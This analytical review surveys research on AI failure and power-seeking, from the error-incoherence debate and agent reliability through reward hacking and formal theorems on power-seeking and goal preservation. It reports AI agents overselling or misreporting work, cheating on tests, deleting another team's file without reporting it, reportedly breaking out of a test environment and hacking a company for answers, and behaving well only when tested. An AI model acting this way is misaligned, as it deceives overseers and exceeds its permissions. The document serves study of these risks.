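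One of the study's researchers replied that developers already work hard to reduce total error, so the interesting question is what the remaining failures will look like. That is reasonable to study, but a risk analyst also needs to know how harmful each kind of failure would be. A model that rarely fails systematically could still be more dangerous than one that often fails erratically, if its systematic failures are far more harmful.

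The critique also objects to the word "incoherence" because readers will take it in its ordinary sense. The researchers largely accepted this. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that the study did not cover other relevant kinds of coherence, such as whether errors within a single attempt are correlated. The revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence".

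Consistency within an attempt matters a great deal for risk. Suppose an agent picks one of a hundred wrong goals at random when it starts a task, then pursues that goal competently for a week. Its failures would look erratic across repeated attempts, but any one attempt could do the kind of damage that people fear from a goal-directed system. Error-incoherence also doesn't measure whether a model's preferences are coherent in the sense used in money-pump arguments. A model with cyclical preferences could make the same losing trades every time, so its errors would be consistent.

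According to the critique, coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent and describe the effect of length as their most robust finding. The paper's abstract still describes larger models as more incoherent "in several settings", which is true but emphasizes the results that fit the conjecture.

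The disagreement is wider over superintelligent systems. Hägele and colleagues argue that systems which reliably optimise one thing are extremely rare among all possible systems of the same general type, so we should not expect training to produce them without considerable effort. The critique replies that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, and training produced those. Developers are also making a considerable effort to build models that can pursue difficult tasks for a long time. Both sides agree that making a system a reliable optimiser takes work, so the argument from rarity does little to settle whether developers will succeed.

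The critique also questions the synthetic optimiser experiment, because the small transformers missed the target through lack of ability, not because they were pursuing a different one. This is a good objection to calling all bias misalignment. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong fails systematically, but it may have learned a false fact. The experiment still gives some evidence about which ability improves faster with size, at least in a very simple setting with a clearly defined target.

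Deceptive systems are a harder case, and according to the critique, the paper basically excludes them by assumption. One of the researchers replied that a deceptive system fits the framework because consistently producing an outcome nobody intended counts as bias. That is right if the measurements include the situations in which the system misbehaves. But a system that recognizes tests and behaves well on them will have low measured bias, so these experiments could not distinguish it from a system with the right goal.

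The original blog post presented the findings as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The revised version calls them "a piece of evidence" for this and adds a paragraph about the method's limits. This is fairer, although the paper's abstract still takes the results to suggest a future of occasional accidents in which AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

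### Reliability and longer tasks

Later work confirms that newer models still fail erratically. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which should remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

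They scored a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Successes in five attempts | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Average consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often did not solve it reliably. They tended to use similar types of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. A combined reliability score, which also covered robustness to changed conditions and how well a model predicts its own success, improved only slightly over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

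The consistency score also depends on accuracy, though in a different way from error-incoherence. When a model improves from no successes to three in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.04, and it becomes consistent again only if it masters the task. Some of the inconsistency of larger models may therefore be a stage on the way to competence, but an inconsistent agent is still hard to rely on, whatever the reason.

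Models can now finish much longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the time horizon Levine reported, which is based on a 50 per cent success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's estimates for November 2026. The time horizon, which was about an hour in March 2025, now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

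We can convert this into a failure rate by assuming that, for each hour of human work a task requires, a model has a constant chance of making a mistake from which it never recovers. That chance is 50 per cent for a model with a time horizon of one hour and about 2.5 per cent for one with a time horizon of 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but errors that ruin a task of a given length have clearly become much rarer. This is compatible with the results on error-incoherence, which concern the proportion of remaining errors that vary between attempts, so a system can be erratic and still capable.

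A model's time horizon does not show whether its remaining failures are systematic or erratic. A model that completes half the tasks of a given length might complete the same half every time, or it might complete each task on half of its attempts. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks would distinguish these cases.

Models failed more uniformly in METR's tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. If a model never succeeds, p is 0 and all its error is bias. This would count as a systematic failure, but a lack of skill could easily cause it, and it is no evidence that the models were pursuing some other goal.

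### When training rewards the wrong thing

Hägele and colleagues make a concession that may matter more than their main result. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = the model's average departure from its training objective + the training objective's departure from what the developers intended

Hägele and colleagues believe that the part of bias that comes from a gap between the training objective and what people want was negligible on their own tasks, because everyone wanted correct answers to the exam questions. They worry that this part would dominate where developers specify the training objective badly. A more capable model gets better at achieving its training objective, which reduces its variance and its bias relative to that objective but doesn't narrow the gap between the objective and what people want.

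For example, suppose the bias has two parts of 0.3 each and the variance is 0.36. Total bias is 0.6, so squared bias is 0.36 and error-incoherence is 0.5. If greater capability eliminates the first part of the bias and reduces the variance to 0.01, squared bias falls to 0.09 and error-incoherence falls to 0.1. The model fails far less often, but its remaining failures usually come from doing what it was trained to do. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

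*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes failures that fit this concession. It is one AI safety researcher's account of working on difficult tasks, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated. When asked to reproduce a research paper's findings and run some further tests, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Yet when asked, models usually admitted that they had not followed all the instructions.

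These failures tend to err in the same direction, making work look more successful than it is. Redwood Research suggests that the cause is training that rewards apparent success on tasks that are hard to grade. It attributes most of the behaviour to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than to a coherent misaligned goal or intentional sabotage. Systematic failure is therefore weaker evidence of a unified goal than it may seem, because a collection of bad habits can also produce consistent errors.

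The researcher acknowledges using the models on tasks that make such problems more common and more visible. The researcher also estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that developers will greatly reduce these particular problems within a year, but expects similar ones to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

More recent figures suggest that developers can reduce cheating, at least on the tasks that testers measure. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Each variant of a scenario ran five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

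OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Two other Google models from November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. Astra is one of the most capable public models, so a highly capable model evidently need not cheat often. The true rates may be higher than the measured ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to monitor its own tests for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

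An average cheating rate does not show whether a model's failures are systematic, meaning that they recur on the same tasks, or erratic. A model could reach 8 per cent by cheating every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or by cheating 8 per cent of the time in each. In the first case, a developer could find and fix the two situations. In the second, one run without cheating would be little help in predicting the next. Rates for each scenario would distinguish these cases and be more useful to a risk analyst than the average.

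Cheating can also involve a long series of steps toward one goal. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A single incident cannot establish how common such failures are, but it shows that failures on long tasks are not always the aimless kind that the hot mess conjecture predicts.

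When agents work together, a failure that begins erratically can become systematic. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated after being told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

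The habit also carried over to new tasks. On a different problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen cheating accepted cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Chance may largely determine whether the first agent cheats, but once it has, most of the agents around it may fail in the same way.

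This weakens the main remedy for erratic failure. Averaging n answers divides their variance by n only if the errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the share of the variance that remains is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging the answers of 16 agents leaves 6 per cent of the variance of a single answer if the answers are independent, but 53 per cent if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more agents could never reduce the variance below half.

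## Does the case for power-seeking depend on full rationality?

An agent that makes frequent mistakes could still seek power. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. It combines the claim that power, resources and survival would be useful for most goals with the claim that agents will pursue them. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the second claim does not follow from the first.

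Being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's own goals, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one. Gallow values the money less than the time it would take to get it, and the attempt might fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what one would have to give up to get it, the chance of success and the alternatives. When someone says that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power, they could mean that power would be useful to the AI or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue power. Gallow thinks people often defend the first claim and then rely on the second.

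In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a related objection to Bostrom's argument, which needs the premise that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources "promotes" almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither of two philosophical accounts of promoting a goal, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits a goal, supports this premise.

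Only the second of Gallow's claims requires any rationality, because an agent has to notice that power is useful, judge that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and act on that judgement. The question is how well it has to do these things.

### Pac-Man and the six utility functions

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that an agent can tend to seek power even if it is far from optimal. They extend a 2021 theorem by Turner and other colleagues that covered only optimal agents. Their main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple.

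There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. For each, the table shows what an expected utility maximiser would do and how often an agent following the Boltzmann rule would choose death. An agent following this rule picks better options more often but doesn't always pick the best.

| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | A maximiser chooses | Chance of death at β = 1 | Chance of death at β = 0.05 |
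|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | 0.993 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | 0.993 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | 0.007 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | 0.007 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Under 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Under 0.001 | 0.25 |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases. Turner and Tadepalli attribute this to the agent being "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Two of the six utility functions make the maximiser choose death. In either one, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. The swaps therefore produce four different utility functions that favour survival.

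Their theorem generalises this. Suppose A and B are sets of outcomes, and n swaps each turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B. If no two swaps ever produce the same result, then at least n times as many of a setting's rearrangements favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

The theorem applies to many procedures besides maximising. An agent that picks an ending at random qualifies trivially, because it is more likely to survive than to die under every utility function. A "stubborn" agent that always chooses death does not qualify, because changing its settings never changes its choice.

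The Boltzmann agent's chance of survival, averaged over the six cases, is two thirds at every level of rationality, from β = 0 to a perfect maximiser. If p, q and r are its chances of picking the endings worth 10, 5 and 0, they add up to 1 whatever β is. Death is worth 10 in two of the six cases, 5 in two and 0 in two, so the agent's average chance of dying is (2p + 2q + 2r) / 6, or one third.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts the settings in which survival is more likely than death, instead of averaging probabilities. By this count, oddly, making the agent less rational strengthens its tendency to survive. At β = 1, survival is more likely in four of the six settings. At β = 0.05, it is more likely in all six, because the agent is too erratic to choose death reliably even when it values death most.

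### A count of outcomes is not a plan

Agents tend to survive in this example because two of the three possible outcomes are survival with a piece of fruit. A maximiser with one of the four favourable utility functions survives because that function ranks a piece of fruit highest. A random agent survives two thirds of the time, although it isn't seeking anything. Turner and Tadepalli call both power-seeking, in the sense that the agent ends up where it has more options. This is a reasonable technical definition, but it doesn't require the agent to be competent at anything.

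Gaining power over people would presumably take many steps. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a right action and a wrong action worth 1 less, and any wrong action ruins the plan.

| β | Average chance of surviving in Pac-Man | Chance of completing the 20-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | About one in a million |
| 1 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 67% | 38% |
| 5 | 67% | 87% |

The first column of results does not change with rationality, while the second depends almost entirely on it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a weakly rational agent could gain power through a long plan. Counting may even give a reason to doubt this, since most random sequences of actions leave an agent no more powerful than before.

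The case for power-seeking still does not depend on full rationality. An agent with a β of 5 is not a maximiser, yet it would complete this plan most of the time. An agent that could correct its mistakes would need less reliability at each step. Cyclical preferences would not stop an agent either, if they concerned matters that never came up during the plan. But the agent does need to keep working towards the same end, without ruinous errors, for as long as the plan takes. The length of the tasks a system can finish is more direct evidence of this ability than whether it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

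### A perfectly rational agent with random desires

Full rationality may not be enough for power-seeking either. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that is ideally rational but whose desires are unknown. Gallow represents this ignorance by assigning a random utility to each way the world could go. The utilities are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount.

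Under these assumptions, when Sia faces a single choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either one. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated cases.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known outcome, while each of two others leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. The expected utility of each uncertain act is an average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be very high or very low than the utility of the known outcome. If the utilities follow the same normal distribution, the certain act has about a 37 per cent chance of being the best of the three, and the others about 32 per cent each. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst.

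The second bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and their utilities come from the same distribution, the first has only a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia will usually wait.

Sia's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or switch to new desires that will make it take the first prize. Even if Sia also cares about whether its desires change, it is comparing the one outcome of switching with the better of the two outcomes of keeping them. If all three utilities come from the same distribution, Sia will keep its desires two thirds of the time, for the same reason that Pac-Man usually survives.

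None of these biases is a general bias towards survival or resources. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices later, so all else being equal, a Sia that commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

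Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. This weakens any argument that moves from ignorance about an AI's goals straight to a high probability of disaster. But the result about single choices is less damaging than it may seem, because resources are mainly useful for what an agent can do with them later, and a single choice has no later decisions after it. Sequential choices are closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, and there Gallow finds a tendency to keep options open, which would often favour gaining resources.

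### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires it. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal today may fail to achieve it tomorrow, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

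In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan and colleagues, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal, and never finish, unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. According to Southan and colleagues, she is not irrational if she doesn't press it. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting something she knows is necessary for that.

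Another participant distinguishes two ways in which an agent might add up the value of the future:

- Total = Σ V₀(sₜ), where V₀ is the agent's present goal and sₜ is the state of the world at time t.
- Total = Σ Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is whatever goal the agent has at time t.

If Marian uses the first formula, she will press the button, because an unpainted wall scores badly by her current goal. If she uses the second, she may prefer to lose that goal and get an easier one, such as leaving the wall as it is.

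An expected utility maximiser with one fixed utility function over the future uses the first formula, so it has a reason to protect its goal unless changing that goal would better achieve it. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might change its goal if people would otherwise switch it off. The critic's reply seems right for such agents.

In the discussion, Southan says the paper argues only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and does not predict that any agent will do so. Southan also says that preserving a goal is usually rational, and that an AI might do so for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The timing problem therefore narrows the case for power-seeking. We can expect agents that judge the future by what they want now to defend their goals, but we can't assume that every rational agent will. An agent that did not protect its goals could also be dangerous if they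 stayed the same long enough for it to carry out one harmful plan.

### When power predicts choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an expected utility maximiser if we know how much power each option would give it but not what it wants. The paper defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes, and makes this precise in four ways.

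Under the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could do everything there that it could do in the other position, and something else. A maximiser with random goals will choose the more powerful position more than half the time. Under a stricter definition, the more powerful position must extend the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Any maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose that position, and will accept some small risk to get it.

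The other two definitions allow outcomes to be swapped when comparing options, so an agent that can choose between a cherry and an apple has more power than one that can only get a pear. The results are weaker because the agent may prefer the pear to both. Under the stricter of these two definitions, an agent with a randomly chosen goal still prefers the more powerful position more than half the time, but under the looser one the odds may be exactly even.

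Survival usually gives an agent more power in the simplest sense, because a living agent can either do nothing, with roughly the same results as being dead, or do something else. But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent is more likely to choose.

The proof compares two positions, which we can illustrate with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and will get one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1 in 12.

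| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the single bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the single good one. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which position a maximiser is more likely to choose.

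This problem disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would want that, and Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to be almost as attractive. An agent might still turn it down if the attempt required giving up a great deal or if its prospects were already very good. The theory predicts much less in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power.

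Tarsney's result thus narrows the case for power-seeking but doesn't weaken it for the systems people worry about most, which are those with a good chance of overwhelming everyone else. Tarsney also points out that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

The conclusion about absolute power does not depend on Tarsney's assumption of perfect maximisers, because agents following the Boltzmann rule rarely make large mistakes. If absolute power were worth 10 more than the alternative, an agent with a β of only 0.5 would choose it 99.3 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the agent is offered absolute power in a single choice. An agent that had to work for it would face the 20-step problem again.

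An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings but would give way to anyone who suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another, so the risk argument depends on an AI having goals that conflict with people's.

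### Random goals and designed ones

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the risk argument needs a much stronger claim than the theorems provide, namely that many kinds of agent would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control, with catastrophic results. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Similarly, we cannot infer from an agent's incentive to gain power what else it would sacrifice for it.

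Thorstad's main targets include the 2021 theorem that Turner and Tadepalli extended. The theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

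This creates a dilemma. A sophisticated agent might recognise that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them as one shutdown state, in which case we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would resist shutdown. Or the agent might go to Dreamland, which would give its designers an easy way to make it harmless.

The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. The original game has four ghosts, so if we count death by each ghost as a separate ending, there are four ways to die and two ways to survive. A maximiser with randomly assigned utilities then survives only a third of the time, even though we have changed only how we describe the endings. This seriously weakens any forecast that treats a count of outcomes as a probability. It does not affect Tarsney's result for positions that extend an agent's abilities in every direction, because every maximiser that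 cares what happens prefers those positions, whatever the distribution of goals.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an AI's designers. For example, an agent might be able to help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would make helping her the wrong choice, but that is no reason to expect an agent with even moderate moral motivation to harm her. Thorstad raises a similar objection to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent will strip resources from any region of the universe it does not care about if doing so is worthwhile. He replies that the designers in the model could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live.

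Thorstad also objects that these arguments treat AI systems as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. Models can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Bostrom could answer that, as the orthogonality thesis implies, a system can understand a moral reason without being motivated by it. Thorstad accepts that a system might lack this motivation, but wants an argument that it will.

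Turner and Tadepalli tried to connect their theorem to real training. They suggested that different reward functions would give an agent different internal goals, so developers could redirect training much as one can redirect Pac-Man by changing its utilities. If so, most reward functions would produce agents that tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli called this speculation, and Thorstad is right that it goes well beyond what they proved. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, so what is true of most reward functions may not be true of the ones they use.

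The models that oversold their work and cheated on hard tasks also show that developers do not get exactly the goals they want, though the goals these models learned were not random. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens arguments based on random goals more than it weakens Carlsmith's, which has a separate premise about how hard it is to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways. The theorems do not establish that premise, and evidence for it would have to come from studying the systems that training produces.

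## Can the behaviour of a more capable agent be predicted?

Rational behaviour can be much harder to predict than irrational behaviour. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A matcher who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent notices. One who shows heads 80 per cent of the time will lose 80 per cent of rounds to an opponent who always shows tails. The matcher can avoid being exploited only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, which wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does.

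Nobody can predict the next move of a player who does this, but the player's overall record is easy to predict. Over 10,000 rounds, the share of heads will be within one percentage point of half about 95 per cent of the time. Rationality and predictability can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A route planner that always picks the fastest road | A game-playing program that uses random numbers to mix its moves in the right proportions |
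| Irrational | A language model that keeps making the same move against an opponent who exploits it | An agent that completes a task on one attempt and ruins it on the next |

Language models often fall in the bottom left of the table. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models, which were trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. The larger base model lost 49 per cent of the time. Meta's instruction-following version lost 67 per cent, and in some rounds its move was almost certain. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse at these games, so the training that made them more useful also made them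 easier to exploit.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play matching pennies for imaginary money. When these three played the matcher in the ordinary version of the game, each chose the option listed first in the prompt in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster listed each option first half the time, so the totals looked like a 50/50 mix, but anyone who knew the order could have predicted nearly every choice.

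Foster then raised one of the matcher's prizes. In one version, the model could win these amounts:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays Top | $80 | $10 |
| Model plays Bottom | $10 | $20 |

The opponent's prizes had not changed, so an unexploitable matcher would still have played Top half the time. When the models reasoned before answering, they played Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. An opponent who expected this would always play Right, and the model would win about $10 a round instead of the $15 it would average with a 50/50 mix.

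However, Top is the better choice if the opponent plays Left more than one time in eight, and GPT-6 Luna played Left 23 per cent of the time in the opponent's role. Whether a predictable choice is irrational depends on whether the opponent is likely to exploit it.

Foster also let the models request random numbers. This helped them follow a mix specified in the prompt, which none could do reliably without the numbers. Most were still exploitable in the game because they chose the wrong mix.

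### Knowing the result but not the moves

An agent can also be unpredictable because the observer knows too little. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by calculation, but its programmers could not foresee them. If they could have, they could have played as well themselves. They did know that it would try to win and would usually succeed.

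As a chess player gets stronger, a weaker observer becomes less sure of the player's next move but more sure that the player will win. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character and had it rejected as impossible to write.

An observer can expect Deep Blue to win a chess game without knowing which moves it will make, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At every turn, the observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. The observer can't work out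 where all the possible sequences of moves lead, so knowing that Deep Blue chooses well between them adds information that the move-by-move forecasts leave out.

The observer should also interpret surprising moves from the two players differently. An unexpected move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Similarly, when an AI agent does something strange, a risk analyst may not be able to tell from the action alone whether it is a clever step towards a goal or an erratic failure.

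In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn, but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. To predict this, the visitor must know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city. To predict who will win a chess game, an observer also needs to know the rules, since they determine what counts as winning and whether a win is possible.

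Someone who doesn't know the goal cannot predict the result, however capable the agent is. Suppose a chess program gets the result it is aiming for 99 per cent of the time, but we are only 90 per cent sure that it is trying to win and not to lose. The chance that it wins is:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

Making the program perfect would raise the probability that it wins only to 0.9, which is our confidence that it is trying to win. If we thought it equally likely to be trying to win or to lose, the probability would be 0.5 at every level of skill. Greater competence makes us surer that an agent will achieve its goal, but our confidence in a particular result can't rise above our confidence that the agent is aiming for it.

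This limits the use of the chess analogy for superintelligence. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the actions of smarter AIs are harder to predict, but that it is easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". That is plausible if an agent is steering toward something, but it doesn't identify the destination. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from the results it has brought about before, but many goals can fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out.

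Predicting an agent's behaviour from its competence also requires that the agent be competent in the case in question. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that cannot accomplish anything. A human can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, evaluates the position as winning for White. An observer who knew only Stockfish's strength would trust its evaluation and be wrong. AI agents work in settings that vary much more than chess, so a strong average record is even less reliable for predicting what they will do in any one case.

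### Bostrom's three routes and language models

Vingean uncertainty still leaves the problem of finding out an advanced system's goals. In 2012, Bostrom proposed three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives: from its designers' intentions, from a human mind it was modelled on, or from the means that almost any goal would require. His proposal predates general-purpose systems trained on huge amounts of text.

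Bostrom argued that if designers can give a system a goal that it stably pursues, then anyone who knows what they intended can predict the goal. That condition is in doubt for language models, because developers do not write a model's goals into its code. They adjust its parameters until its outputs score well, then test it to find out what it has learned.

The results of training can surprise developers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write it without these wider effects. Developers' intentions are some guide to a model's behaviour, particularly where they can check that behaviour thoroughly, but small changes in training can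 have unintended effects.

The second route applied to software that copies a particular human brain and so might inherit that person's motives. Bostrom warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. Marks and colleagues suggest something similar for language models, though these are not copies of anyone's brain. On their account, a model first learns to imitate many kinds of character by predicting human-written text. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to.

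This would explain the results of the insecure code experiments. A programmer who secretly adds vulnerabilities is probably malicious or careless, while one who adds them on request is just following instructions. Training a model to add them secretly therefore makes its Assistant more like a malicious or careless person. Researchers found some evidence for this inside the models, where a pattern of activity linked to morally questionable characters in ordinary text also drives this kind of misbehaviour. If this account is right, an analyst can use knowledge of human psychology to predict how a model will behave, and dangerous motives will tend to be familiar ones such as ambition or resentment.

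Models may inherit behaviour from fictional characters as well as real people. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that training rewarded this goal, and suspect that the model took it from stories about dangerous AI. Models also make mistakes that few humans would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the underlying model's limited ability to portray its character. But this explanation can cover almost any behaviour that seems out of character, which makes the account harder to refute.

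They are also unsure how complete their account is. The underlying model might have goals of its own that the character does not share, and this could change as training methods change. Many of the findings they explain were surprises at the time, so the account would gain much more support from predicting new results.

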